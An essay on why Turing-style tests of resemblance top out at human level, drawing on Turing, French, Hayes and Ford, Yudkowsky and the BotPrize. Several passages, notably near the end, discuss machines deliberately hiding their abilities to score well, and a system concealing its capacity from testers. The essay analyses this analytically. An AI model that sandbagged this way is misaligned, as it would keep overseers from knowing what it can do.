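# Human-level ceilings in tests of resemblance to people, and how to track superhuman or alien AI

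## How tests of resemblance are scored and why they stop at human level

An indistinguishability test scores a machine by how often judges fail to tell it from a human. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and has to say which of them is the person. Other tests use video games, voices or written answers to fixed questions. Every such test compares the machine with a human reference, the person or group whose behaviour it has to match. A machine that matches the reference exactly gets the highest possible score, which is called the test's ceiling because more ability cannot raise the score any further.

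The human-level ceiling hardly mattered while machines were far below people at most things. Many machines now have superhuman skill, meaning they do some stated task better than the best people can. Some also have what one might call alien competence, which is high ability that relies on methods no person uses or comes with a pattern of strengths and weaknesses no person has. Anyone who worries that such a system could give its owner or itself a decisive lead in hacking, research or persuasion needs a measure that keeps rising past the human level. Scores on a test of resemblance stop rising there because of how they are calculated.

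### Turing's game and the versions in use now

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes a game in which a man and a woman, both out of sight, type answers to an interrogator who has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as with the man, and he offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to deserve discussion.

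Turing measured the machine against a man's success at passing for a woman. Later versions mostly dropped the gender element. *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) lists nine variants. In the one now standard, a computer and a human both try to convince a human judge that they are human.

Turing also forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Many people have since mistaken this forecast for the pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026) and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* both distinguish it from the criterion, and the latter treats the time limit, the percentage and the number of exchanges as settings that an experimenter can adjust. Turing's own expectations depended on the settings. In a 1952 radio discussion, recounted in IEEE Spectrum's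 *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the 1950 game as one in which a judge holds two conversations at once, then says which partner is the machine. Researchers now call this the three-party version. They usually score it by win rate, the share of rounds in which the judge picks the machine as the human. If the judge can only guess, the machine's win rate is 50%.

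In the two-party version, the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is a human or a machine. Turing compared this to an oral examination, where an examiner questions a single candidate to find out whether the candidate understands the subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". The two-party version is easier to run at scale, but a machine's pass rate is misleading unless it is compared with the rate for real people. *Who are you?* cites a game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. The bots thus passed in 40% of their games. In the 4,730 games that *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) analyses, judges accepted human partners as human only 66% of the time, so a machine there would have needed a pass rate of 66%, not 50%, to match people.

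### The slow, wrong sum

Turing saw that too much skill would give a machine away in his game. One of the sample questions in his paper asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The respondent pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, and we can't be sure he intended it, but both the delay and the error are what one would expect from a person doing the sum by hand, and a computer of 1950 needed neither.

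Later in the paper, Turing considered the objection that the interrogator could unmask the machine just by setting it some arithmetic, because of its "deadly accuracy". He replied that a machine built for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". He added that a fault in such a machine would probably show up as a badly chosen mistake, of a kind people don't make. In the 1952 discussion he said that the machine is "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like".

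Turing gave a numerical example in which a machine takes the place of the human. A digital computer has to pass for a differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine whose exact output nobody can predict. Turing suggested that the computer, when asked for the value of pi, should choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 5%, 15%, 55%, 19% and 6%. The computer could calculate pi far more precisely, but that wouldn't help it pass, because it has to make the same errors as the other machine, and make them as often.

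Turing recognised that his test put machines at a disadvantage. He wrote that a man who tried to pass for a computer would do very poorly, because his slowness and bad arithmetic would give him away. Machines, likewise, might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it would not matter if a machine did play well. The test can therefore provide evidence that a machine thinks, but not that it doesn't.

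Turing did not think machines would stop at the human level. His 1950 paper closes with the hope that they will compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, and in a 1951 talk he said that once machines had begun to think, they would probably not take long to surpass human powers. The imitation game could not have shown when this happened, because a machine far above human level would lose if it revealed its ability, and if it hid it, would score the same as a machine that had just reached human level.

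### What the best possible judge can do

The ceiling follows from a short calculation. Take the two-party version and let a fair coin decide whether the judge gets the machine or a member of the reference group. For a given way of questioning, write P for the probabilities with which people in the reference group produce each possible transcript, and Q for the machine's probabilities. The judge's rule for deciding amounts to a list S of the transcripts that will bring the verdict "machine". When the partner is the machine, the judge is right with probability Q(S). When the partner is a person, the judge is right with probability 1 − P(S). Each case comes up half the time, so

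probability of being right = ½ Q(S) + ½ (1 − P(S)) = ½ + ½ (Q(S) − P(S)).

The best judge maximises Q(S) − P(S) by listing exactly those transcripts that the machine produces more often than people do. This largest difference is called the total variation distance, or TV, between P and Q. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q over all transcripts. It is 0 when the two patterns of behaviour are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The best judge is therefore right with probability ½ + TV/2.

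In this formula, skill matters only by making the machine's behavior differ from people's. The machine cannot score better than it does at TV = 0, where the judge can only guess at random.

In Turing's pi example, a computer that always answered 3.14 would match the analyser's most common answer, but the analyser gives other answers 45% of the time. TV is therefore 0.45, and the best judge would be right 72.5% of the time. If the computer always answered 3.1416, which is closer to pi, the judge would be right every time, because the analyser never prints that figure.

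Suppose that 5% of people can do a certain multiplication in the time allowed, and that the judge asks for nothing else. A machine that always gives the correct answer differs from people by 0.95, and the best judge catches it with probability 97.5%. A machine that can never do the multiplication differs by only 0.05, and the best judge catches it with probability 52.5%. The incapable machine therefore outscores the capable one, escaping detection in 47.5% of rounds rather than 2.5%. A machine that answers correctly 5% of the time matches people, so the judge can do no better than guess, with a 50% chance of being right. The three-party version gives the same figures. When the judge compares a human with the always-correct machine, the human fails in 95% of rounds and the judge can tell which is which. In the other 5%, both answer correctly and the judge has to guess, so the judge is right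 in 97.5% of rounds overall.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) asked people to tell human from AI answers to questions about short stories of deception, irony and misunderstanding. Of the 120 answers from the language model GPT-4, 119 were correct, compared with 295 of the 400 human answers. In a two-party game, a judge who knew only whether each answer was correct could have been right about 63% of the time by treating mistakes as a sign of humanity. To prevent this, the researchers kept only correct answers from both sides. That was sensible for their purpose, but it also removed the model's advantage in accuracy from the comparison.

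Real judges fall well short of the best possible one. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between judges failing because the texts really overlap and judges failing because they miss differences that are there. In their data, the judges missed a lot. A simple statistical classifier using features such as typing errors, punctuation and length could tell the human answer from the newer GPT-5's with 92.5% accuracy. On a scale of sensitivity where zero means guessing, people scored between 0.27 and 0.77 on the same pairs, depending on whether they had to find the human answer or the AI one. GPT-5 scored about 2 as a judge. A machine's win rate against human judges therefore depends both on how closely it resembles people and on how weak the judges are. The formula also implies that the best possible judge is right at least 50% of the time. Luck aside, machine win rates above 50%, like those in UC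 San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, can only come from judges who mistake signs of AI for signs of a person.

The score depends just as much on the questions, because skill at multiplication cannot add to the distance if nobody asks a multiplication question. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, note that in recent Turing tests with human judges, only 3% of conversations used logic or mathematics and fewer than 6% used other general knowledge questions. Longer questioning also helps a good judge. In their own experiments, where language models imitated and judged one another, Claude Opus 4.6 spotted Gemini 3.1 Pro posing as another Claude in 40% of games with one turn and 90% of games with three or more.

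### Three separate claims

People who say that such tests "stop at human level" may mean any of three things. The first is that the score saturates. Once the top machines all behave like the reference, they all score at or near the ceiling, and the test no longer separates them. The second is that showing more skill than the reference lowers the score. The third is that a machine better than people and a machine worse than people both fail, and the result doesn't show which is which.

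These can occur separately. A school exam marked out of 100 has a maximum score, but pupils don't lose marks for knowing more than the syllabus. And if judges wrote down their reasons, such as "too quick at sums", an experimenter could tell whether a machine was better or worse than people at a task, even though the quick machine would still lose.

Saturation is the most secure of the three because it depends only on the fact that a distance cannot fall below zero. It holds whatever the machine does with its extra ability. The penalty applies only to excess skill that the judge can see. A machine that could do the multiplication every time but chooses to get it right in only 5% of rounds scores a perfect 50%, the same as a machine that can only succeed 5% of the time. A top mark therefore shows that a machine has enough ability to match the reference on the questions asked and to hide any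 excess, but it sets no upper limit on what the machine can do. The penalty falls on machines that cannot or will not hide their skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, so the question "Are you a machine?" would be enough to expose it.

If half of all people can do a sum, a machine that always gets it right and one that always gets it wrong are both at a distance of 0.5 from the reference. The best judge tells each from a person 75% of the time, so the score doesn't show whether a machine does better or worse than people.

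When only 5% of people can do a sum, a machine that always gets it right stands out far more than one that always gets it wrong, which is why the capable machine was caught so often. If 95% of people can do the sum, the best judge catches the always-correct machine 52.5% of the time and the incapable one 97.5%. On tasks that most people can do, resemblance and skill mostly rise together, so a test of resemblance is a fair but rough guide to progress while machines are still catching up. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, judges accepted ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, as human in 22% of games. They accepted GPT-3.5, a far more capable system, in 5% to 20% of games, depending on which of four sets of instructions it was given. The top figure rests on only 79 games, so the two may really have been level, but a test of ability would have put them far apart.

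### Moving the reference

If the human reference sets the ceiling, an obvious remedy is to choose a better reference. Suppose people trained in mental arithmetic can do the multiplication 90% of the time, and a team with a pocket calculator can always do it. The best judge's chance of catching each machine then changes as follows.

| Human reference | Machine always right | Machine right 5% of the time | Machine never right |
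|---|---|---|---|
| Average people (5% succeed) | 97.5% | 50% | 52.5% |
| Trained calculators (90% succeed) | 55% | 92.5% | 95% |
| Team with a pocket calculator (100% succeed) | 50% | 97.5% | 100% |

When the machines are compared with the team, the most capable one now gets the best score and the other two are ranked correctly. But a stronger reference only raises the ceiling and doesn't remove it. The problem is solved for this sum, and it returns when the most capable machine can do a task that the team cannot, or does the same task in a hundredth of the time.

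A strong reference also requires more knowledge from the other participants, since comparing a model with an expert is of little use if the judge doesn't know how experts answer. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which reports that a leading language model passed a Turing test in Finland, argues that the outcome depends on at least four things: the model's competence in the subject, its instructions, the marks of expertise that the human participants share, and how well those participants understand what AI systems can do compared with human experts.

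The reference can also move down, sometimes because of the character a machine chooses to play. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled 33% of the judges in a competition, which some people announced as a pass. A judge who believes in the boy expects gaps in his English and general knowledge, so the program needed less ability to match those expectations. *Who are you?* narrows the reference further, to one particular person. In that version, a machine can give itself away by remembering something that the person it imitates has forgotten.

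The reference need not be human. Mitropolsky and colleagues define a game for any two agents, A and B. A passes if B, acting as judge, can tell A's imitation of B from another copy of B with probability at most ½ + ε, where ε is a small margin. They ran 2,160 such games among nine language models, and the resulting ranking broadly matched those from standard tests of ability. This is evidence that imitation draws on general skill, at least among systems that have seen plenty of one another's output. But one of their proofs shows that a highly capable agent can still fail to imitate another. In the proof, every copy of B shares a secret password, and B begins by asking for it. An A that has never met B fails however capable it is, but would pass perfectly if it could first ask a copy of B for the password.

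### Four kinds of task beyond the human level

Some comparisons with people don't stop at human level. Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, sorts tasks by what happens to the measurement once a machine matches human performance.

He calls the Turing test a case of "ceiling" because the goal is human behaviour, and nothing can be better at being human than a human. Programs that generate realistic human voices are another case.

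Hernández-Orallo uses Pac-Man as an example of a "projectional" task, where the scale continues past human level. A score on such a task can show that a machine has surpassed people, but not by how much. One program reached the game's maximum of 999,990 points, against 266,330 for the best human player and about 15,693 for an average one. That is about 4 times the best player's score and about 64 times the average player's, but Hernández-Orallo regards such ratios as meaningless because the game's designer chose the points arbitrarily.

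Experimenters make "transitional" tasks harder once machines have caught up. For example, they can add blur or visual noise to the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition, so that the test still distinguishes between good systems. The amount of distortion then provides a scale that the original percentage of correct labels did not.

A task's place in this scheme depends on both the task and how people score it. If judges have to decide whether a Pac-Man player is a person or a program, Pac-Man becomes a ceiling task, and the record-breaking program ranks near the bottom.

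"Universal" tasks are scored without reference to a human standard. In Hernández-Orallo's example of diagnosing brain cancer, the right answer is whether the patient develops the disease within, for example, five years, regardless of what any expert predicted. Researchers can work out what makes some cases harder than others and place doctors and machines in the same space of difficulty. This kind of measurement is the most demanding to build because it needs meaningful units, cases harder than any a person could solve, and a way to check the answers. Where those exist, a system that outperforms every physician gets a higher score on the same scale.

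## The seagull test and whether the ceiling matters

Turing's critics think his test can't reveal much about intelligence, because so many capable things would fail it. His defenders reply that it doesn't matter if some intelligent things fail, as long as everything that passes is intelligent. The best-known illustration of this dispute is the seagull test.

### A test for flight

In Robert French's *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the people of a large Nordic island know only one flying animal, the seagull. Two philosophers there try to define flight. Moving through the air isn't enough, because a tossed pebble does that. Staying aloft would include clouds, smoke and balloons, and having wings and feathers would include penguins. They give up on a definition and borrow Turing's idea. They watch two radar screens, one tracking a real gull and the other a machine whose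 inventor says it can fly, and may run any experiment they like on both. If they can never tell which is which, they certify that the machine flies.

The Seagull Test rightly rules out bullets, soap bubbles and snowballs. But helicopters and jets fail it too, as do bats, beetles, albatrosses and hummingbirds. French suspects that only seagulls would pass, and maybe only seagulls from that island. His philosophers accept this because they want a sufficient condition for flight, and they warn inventors that "failing the Test proves nothing".

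So the test is useless for measuring how well anything other than a seagull flies. A jet and a soap bubble both fail, because on radar the jet's speed and the bubble's drift immediately distinguish them from seagulls.

French also complains that the Turing test has no degrees, although intelligence plainly does. He ranks spiders below sparrows, sparrows below dogs, and eight-year-old children below adults. Researchers now report win rates, which weakens this complaint, but win rates measure only how closely a machine resembles a person. An albatross might well score better than a jet on the island's seagull test, and the scores wouldn't show which of them could cross an ocean faster.

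French accepts that a machine which passed the Turing test would have to be intelligent, so citing his seagull analogy to show that a pass is worthless goes further than he did. Anything that matched a gull in every experiment the islanders could devise would certainly be flying, and he accepts the equivalent for minds. He separates this philosophical claim of Turing's from the pragmatic claim that people would build such a machine before long, and he attacks only the pragmatic claim. Ten years later, in *Peeking Behind the Screen*, he still held that any machine which passed Turing's original test would be intelligent.

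### Questions about breakfast cereal

French's attack on the pragmatic claim depends on what he calls subcognitive questions, which expose the unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime. His first example uses the laboratory finding that people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". An interrogator could measure such reaction times in a group of people the day before the test, give both candidates the same task, and pick as human the one whose times are more like the group's.

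A critic might call this unfair because reaction times seem to have little to do with intelligence, so French offers questions that look ordinary. How plausible is "Flugblogs", from 0 to 10, as the name of a new breakfast cereal? How plausible is "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, or as the surname of a glamorous film star? No dictionary lists these words, but English speakers react to them in similar ways because "Flugly" calls up "snugly", "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling. Other questions use only everyday words, such as "How good are dry leaves as hiding places?" or "How good are pens as weapons?" The interrogator asks a group of people 50 to 100 of these questions beforehand, averages their ratings, and judges the candidate whose ratings are closer to the averages to be the human.

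French doubts that anyone could ban such questions. A test of intelligence has to include analogies and borderline cases of categories, and people handle these with the same web of associations. That web depends partly on the body. A being just like us but with eyes on its knees would experience bicycles, crowded corridors and long trousers differently, and enough questions would expose it, though nobody thinks eye position has anything to do with intelligence. French thinks an intelligent machine needs some web of associations, but not necessarily a human one.

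A review of two conference volumes, *The Legacy of Alan Turing, Volumes 1 and 2*, raises three objections to French's argument. First, Turing's rules let the interrogator ask questions but not attach timing equipment, so the interrogator would notice a pause of 30 seconds but not the fractions of a second that matter in the bread-and-butter task. Second, a machine could pose as a foreigner, which French rules out by assuming that everyone in the game shares a culture. Third, the reviewers note that Turing predicted success only against an average interrogator with five minutes, who is unlikely to have survey results.

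French's claim that a machine would need to have lived a human life has fared worst. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, showed that a simple program with no body could give suitable answers to a sample of French's own questions using statistics from a large collection of text. People write down many of their associations, so a machine can learn them from text. Large language models do this on a far greater scale. In a UC San Diego experiment, judges took one of them, GPT-4.5, for the human 73% of the time. Those judges had no survey to compare its answers with, so the result doesn't show how GPT-4.5 would do against French's interrogator.

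Even that interrogator could go wrong, because she looks for the candidate whose ratings are closest to the average, and real people's ratings vary around it. Suppose that individual ratings typically differ from the group's average by two points, and that a machine's ratings always stay within one point of it. Over 50 questions she would almost always pick the machine as the human. A better judge would also look at the spread and notice that the machine's ratings were too close to the average.

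### What a pass is worth

French's seagull argument doesn't refute Turing's reply to the objection that machines might think in unhuman ways. Turing replied that this wouldn't matter if a machine could still play the game well. His reply works only if some machine can pass, which is why French aimed at the pragmatic claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes Turing's point more bluntly, calling the charge of human chauvinism "completely beside the point". Turing said that success in conversation would be good grounds for crediting a machine with intelligence like ours, but he never said that nothing else could be intelligent.

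The most developed defence of those grounds comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose 1985 essay "Can Machines Think?" French recommends as a defence of the philosophical claim. Dennett's quick-probe assumption is that nothing could win Turing's game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. A judge can ask about anything, and innocent-looking questions can require a lot of knowledge. For example, a sentence might say that a council refused some marchers a permit because "they" advocated violence. To work out who "they" are, a reader has to know something about councils, marchers and permits. If "advocated" becomes "feared", the answer changes. A few such questions sample an enormous range of abilities, much as a blood sample represents all of a patient's blood.

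Dennett also saw how a quick probe can fail. In his test for great cities, a visitor must be able, on a randomly chosen day, to hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. The test works well until officials in a dull town learn of it, hire some musicians, a few athletes and a cook, and rent a Rembrandt. Dennett thought no similarly easy trick would survive unrestricted questioning by a judge trying to expose the machine.

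The philosopher James Moor defends the test more cautiously, treating a pass as inductive evidence of thinking rather than a definition of it. The weight of that evidence depends on how searching the questions were and on what else is known about the machine. Someone who accepts a pass can later change their mind after examining how the machine works. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) starts from the same tension. Philosophers have mostly concluded that passing isn't sufficient for intelligence, yet if a machine really did pass a full-scale test, denying that it was intelligent would seem mere stubbornness.

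Moor's version seems like the right one to keep, because actual tests are rarely thorough. Judges in recent experiments seldom asked about logic or general knowledge, and some even accepted ELIZA as a person. Passing with such judges is weak evidence about the thousands of abilities they never tested. The evidence would be much stronger if an AI passed several days of questioning by a panel of suspicious specialists.

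But even the best pass doesn't establish an upper limit on what the machine can do. Dennett's "indefinitely many other" intelligent things are things that people can do. Neither he, Moor, nor Turing in his reply gives any reason to expect the test to detect a machine that could do more. They were defending the test as evidence of thought, and the ceiling doesn't weaken it for that purpose, but it seriously limits the test's use for measuring how far a machine has surpassed people.

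### Artificial con artists

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford object to the test as a research goal. To win, a machine must talk as a person does, but it must also work out how to give the right impression, watch for signs that its human rival seems mechanical, and hide any talents that people lack. They conclude that anyone who sets out to pass the test will build "an artificial con artist". A winner of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test competition, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then corrected it at human speed. In the same competition, some judges mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative, well-constructed paragraphs.

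Hayes and Ford also compared artificial intelligence with flight. Would-be aviators copied beaks, feathers and flapping for centuries, which was reasonable while nobody knew which parts mattered. They made rapid progress once they stopped imitating birds and treated lift, power and control as separate problems. The resulting aircraft can fly at three times the speed of sound but can't land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea. Hayes and Ford expected AI to be just as uneven. By the standards of the test, they wrote, a collection of useful AI techniques would be "both far too good and far too bad". They blamed the test for leading researchers to disown machines with this kind of alien competence.

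They also object to the test's experimental design. Psychology students learn early not to design an experiment that succeeds by finding no difference, since the experimenters may just not have looked hard enough. A machine passes when judges detect no difference, so a pass could mean that the machine is good or that the judges are poor. Their further objection, that the game cannot measure partial progress, overlooks win rates, as French's complaint about degrees does. But their objection to the design is sound, and better judges would only partly answer it, because a pass would be harder to get but the top mark would still be "no difference found".

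Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), also blames the judges, who might "discriminate too well" and reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style of answering. Block considers asking judges whether each candidate is as intelligent as an average person, instead of which one is the machine. He thinks the bias would return, because judges would tend to look down on an unfamiliar style of thought. The same judges may also be too generous. ELIZA had no intelligence at all, but its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A single score based on human verdicts therefore mixes errors in both directions.

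Donald Michie, a wartime colleague of Turing's, pointed out that a machine may give itself away by explaining its judgements too well, as well as by its speed or arithmetic. He called this superarticulacy, and *The Legacy of Alan Turing* summarises the idea. Human experts are often bad at explaining how they reach their judgements, which made it hard for engineers to transfer their knowledge into expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions. The engineers also wanted these programs to explain themselves, and if they succeed, a judge may notice that the program's explanations are better than a human expert's.

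In a later paper, *Discovery as Collaboration*, Michie distinguishes simulating human thought from the technological purposes of machine intelligence. A simulation has to preserve the gaps in what people can explain. For technological purposes, he writes, "we can aim higher", and a program can put into words even a fast skill that its human practitioners perform without reflection. This superarticulacy is useful because other people and machines can learn a skill that experts carry only in their heads once it has been written down. A test of resemblance would count the same ability as a defect.

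### Can an imitator exceed what it imitates?

There is a good argument that the ceiling matters less than this suggests. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that learning from human writing doesn't stop language models from becoming cleverer than the people who wrote it. If he is right, a machine with a perfect score for human likeness may still have far more ability than any human.

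Yudkowsky's argument depends on how the models learn. During training, a model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If it gave probability q to the one that came next, its loss at that point is −ln q, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. Writing a sentence and predicting it are different tasks. Yudkowsky imagines someone who makes up nonsense words and ends with "mongo", which takes no skill. A predictor that considers 10,000 nonsense words equally likely has a loss of 9.2 at that word. A mind that knew the speaker well enough to give "mongo" a 20% chance would have a loss of 1.6. Training therefore still favours better prediction long after a model has become as good as the speaker at producing nonsense.

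Someone can write "10403 = 101 × 103" by starting with the two primes and multiplying them. A reader who has seen only 10403 and wants to predict the rest has to find the factors, and when the primes have several hundred digits, no known method lets a person do that in practice. Yudkowsky doesn't expect models to do it either, but he uses the example to show that a predictor may need more intelligence than the writer. Similarly, researchers writing the results section of a scientific paper only have to report what happened, while a model has to predict it.

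A model that learns from many people can also surpass each of them in a simpler way. Suppose that on every question in a quiz, 70% of people choose the right answer and the rest choose various wrong ones, and that a model learns these proportions exactly. If it answers at random in the same proportions, it gets 70% of the questions right, and a judge who sees its answer to any one question can only guess whether it came from a person. If it always gives the most common answer, it gets every question right.

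One commenter on Yudkowsky's post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepts that text prediction doesn't stop at human level but rejects the claim that it is harder than "being an actual human". The commenter argues that human brains predict too, and that predicting everything that reaches the senses has no human-level limit either. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to rebut the idea that imitating human text can't produce abilities humans lack. Another commenter saw no reason to think that existing designs could ever become such good predictors. That objection concerns how far training will get, and doesn't affect the narrower point that the training goal itself has no human ceiling. A later reviewer added that developers now also train models in other ways, so the limits of pure text prediction now matter less in practice.

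Yudkowsky's argument thus removes one reason for thinking that machines stop at human level, but it doesn't help anyone measure how far they have gone. He compares a powerful predictor to an actress who plays you, guesses which mistakes you would make, and makes them. She need not be as error-prone as you are. But in an indistinguishability test she, like the machine that hid its skill at multiplication, would score the same as a machine that really has your limitations.

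Training can reward an ability that a Turing test penalizes, such as factoring huge numbers. A model that could find the prime factors of a huge number would have a lower loss on texts that list them. But if a judge in a Turing test asked for those factors, people couldn't answer, so the model would have to withhold them to pass as human.

An experimenter can get around this by telling the machine to stop imitating a person and do its best. That requires the machine's cooperation and a different test, with right answers or a practical goal in place of a human reference. Block distinguished a disposition to act intelligently from a capacity to do so, and mentioned a machine that has the capacity but doesn't use it because it believes that acting intelligently is not in its interest. In 1981 this was a technical point about behaviourism, but it is a practical problem for a tester who suspects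 that a system might hide its abilities. The Turing test makes the problem worse because it gives the highest marks to machines that hide their abilities successfully.

### A low rung on the ladder

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy and linguistics to machine learning, claimed in a *Nature* comment that machines have reached human-level intelligence. They argued that, by reasonable standards, current language models already have artificial general intelligence, meaning broad competence across many domains with real depth in each. Their claim might seem to depend on the Turing test, which language models now pass.

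Passing the Turing test plays a modest part in their case. According to a UC San Diego article by Erika Johnson, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, "Turing-test level", consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They place frontier models in the first two tiers and say that general intelligence doesn't require the third, since very few people would reach it.

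This is close to Moor's inductive reading. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the authors as saying that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates". Their lowest tier, as Johnson describes it, is a level of competence. A machine that conversed brilliantly but in an obviously unhuman style would fail Turing's game and still have the literacy and conversation that this tier requires. The authors hold that intelligence need not follow a human model, so they can count the helicopter as flying. They have to turn to olympiads and research problems to show anything above ordinary conversation, and there an answer gets credit for being right rather than for sounding human.

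The comment drew sharp replies. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, published on Gary Marcus's newsletter, argues that the comment redefines general intelligence and wrongly equates success on individual tasks with intelligence as a whole. In the discussion on Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could do anything that a keyboard conversation can test, and nobody would call it intelligent. He thinks people are right to treat the same behaviour as better evidence of intelligence in a human than in a computer, because they know the human produced it in roughly the way they would.

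Maudlin's objection counts against inferring intelligence from behaviour, whether in a chat or an olympiad, but not against inferring ability. If a look-up table could supply a working method for breaking into a bank, the bank would be in the same danger whether or not the table understood anything. To assess that danger, a tester would have to check whether the method works, and a judge's opinion about whether a person wrote it wouldn't help.

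## Bots and chatbots judged more human than people

In at least two contests, judges accepted machines as human more often than they accepted real people. One was a 2012 video-game competition, and the other was a chat experiment with language models, published as a preprint in 2025 and in a journal in 2026. These scores need explaining because tests of resemblance have their ceiling at human level. The machines scored higher than people partly because they held back some of their abilities, and partly because the judges had wrong ideas about how people behave.

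### The 2012 BotPrize

The BotPrize, which began in 2008, was a competition for game bots, the computer-controlled characters in video games. It used Unreal Tournament 2004, a first-person shooter in which players score points by eliminating one another. Bots played against one another and about an equal number of people. According to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary*, every player carried a "judging gun" alongside the usual weapons to tag opponents as human or bot.

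A bot's humanness rating was the percentage of judgements that tagged it as human. The highest-rated bot won the year's contest, but the grand prize required a rating above 50%, as Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen explain in *BotPrize 2012 Champion*. Nobody won the grand prize until 2012, when two bots did. MirrorBot, by the Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu, scored 52.2%. UT^2, which Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen built at the University of Texas at Austin, scored 51.9%. The next bot scored 36.0%, and the other three between 16.0% and 26.1%. The human players averaged only about 40%.

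Each tag was a separate verdict on one player, as in the two-party version of the Turing test, so a bot that behaved exactly like the human players would have scored about 40%. To reach the 50% threshold, a bot had to be judged human more often than the human players were.

UT^2 received only 27 judgements and MirrorBot 23, which means that 14 and 12 of them were "human". With one fewer each, the bots would have scored 48.1% and 47.8%, and nobody would have won the grand prize. Getting 14 out of 27 is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 69%. These are too few judgements to show that either winner was more convincing than a typical person, or even than the bot in third place. Miikkulainen told UT Austin News that the result was "not a fluke", and UT^2's win in a warm-up competition a month earlier gives his claim some support.

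The judges were also poor at telling people from bots. They tagged people as human about 40% of the time and the six bots as human 34% of the time on average. With equal numbers of people and bots, the judges would have been right about 53% of the time.

### Limited aim, grudges and mirroring

UT^2 worked from a list of behaviours in order of priority, such as freeing itself when stuck, picking up a good weapon, and fighting or chasing an opponent. At each moment it carried out the first one whose conditions held. It explored the arena and escaped when stuck by replaying recordings of how people had moved through the same spot. This made it look more human and also play better, because it got stuck less often.

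For close combat, the team used neuroevolution, which tests many small neural networks, keeps the best and varies them to produce the next generation. The goals were to deal as much damage as possible, take as little as possible, and avoid running into walls. Schrum told UT Austin News that if eliminating enemies were the only goal, "a bot will evolve toward having perfect aim". To keep UT^2 from seeming inhuman, the team made its shots less accurate when it moved fast or fired from far away, and let its skill evolve within those limits. Turing had proposed deliberate mistakes in arithmetic for the same purpose.

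UT^2 also copied human behaviour that doesn't help a player win. People with a grudge will pursue an opponent even when it is a bad idea, so the bot did too. It also pretended to take part in the judging.

MirrorBot relied on mirroring, the human habit of copying the person one is dealing with. Polceanu's paper *MirrorBot* argues that mirroring helped make the bot seem human. A bot that copies the movements of a human opponent, who is also the judge, gets human-like behavior directly from that person and needs to know much less about how people play in general.

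UT^2's makers also reported a finding that seems to point the other way. At least in this game, networks that fought better also fought more like humans. After the warm-up contest, the university's computer science department, UTCS, quoted Miikkulainen as saying that a network "evolved to be good also acted much like humans do". The team had also considered rewarding the networks for similarity to recorded human play, but found that it didn't need to.

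I think both accounts can be true. Miikkulainen was talking about a network that chose how to move, which weapon to use and when to shoot. Many game bots of the time were worse than people at such things, and UTCS describes them as predictable, mechanical and prone to mistakes that people would be unlikely to make. Improving at these things made bots more like people. But a program could easily aim better than any human, so the team had to limit its aim. Good play under human limitations may well look human, but we can't infer from that how good play would look without them.

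### A thousand five-minute chats

The chat experiment was much larger. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Jones and Bergen recruited 284 people, 126 of them psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human being compared with an AI system. The judge chatted with the person and the AI system on a split screen and had up to five minutes to decide which was which. The analysis covers 1,023 rounds, with a median length of eight messages.

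Jones and Bergen tested three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. They also included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, to check that the judges could detect a weak imitation of a person. They delayed each machine's messages based on message length, since instant replies would have made the machines easy to identify.

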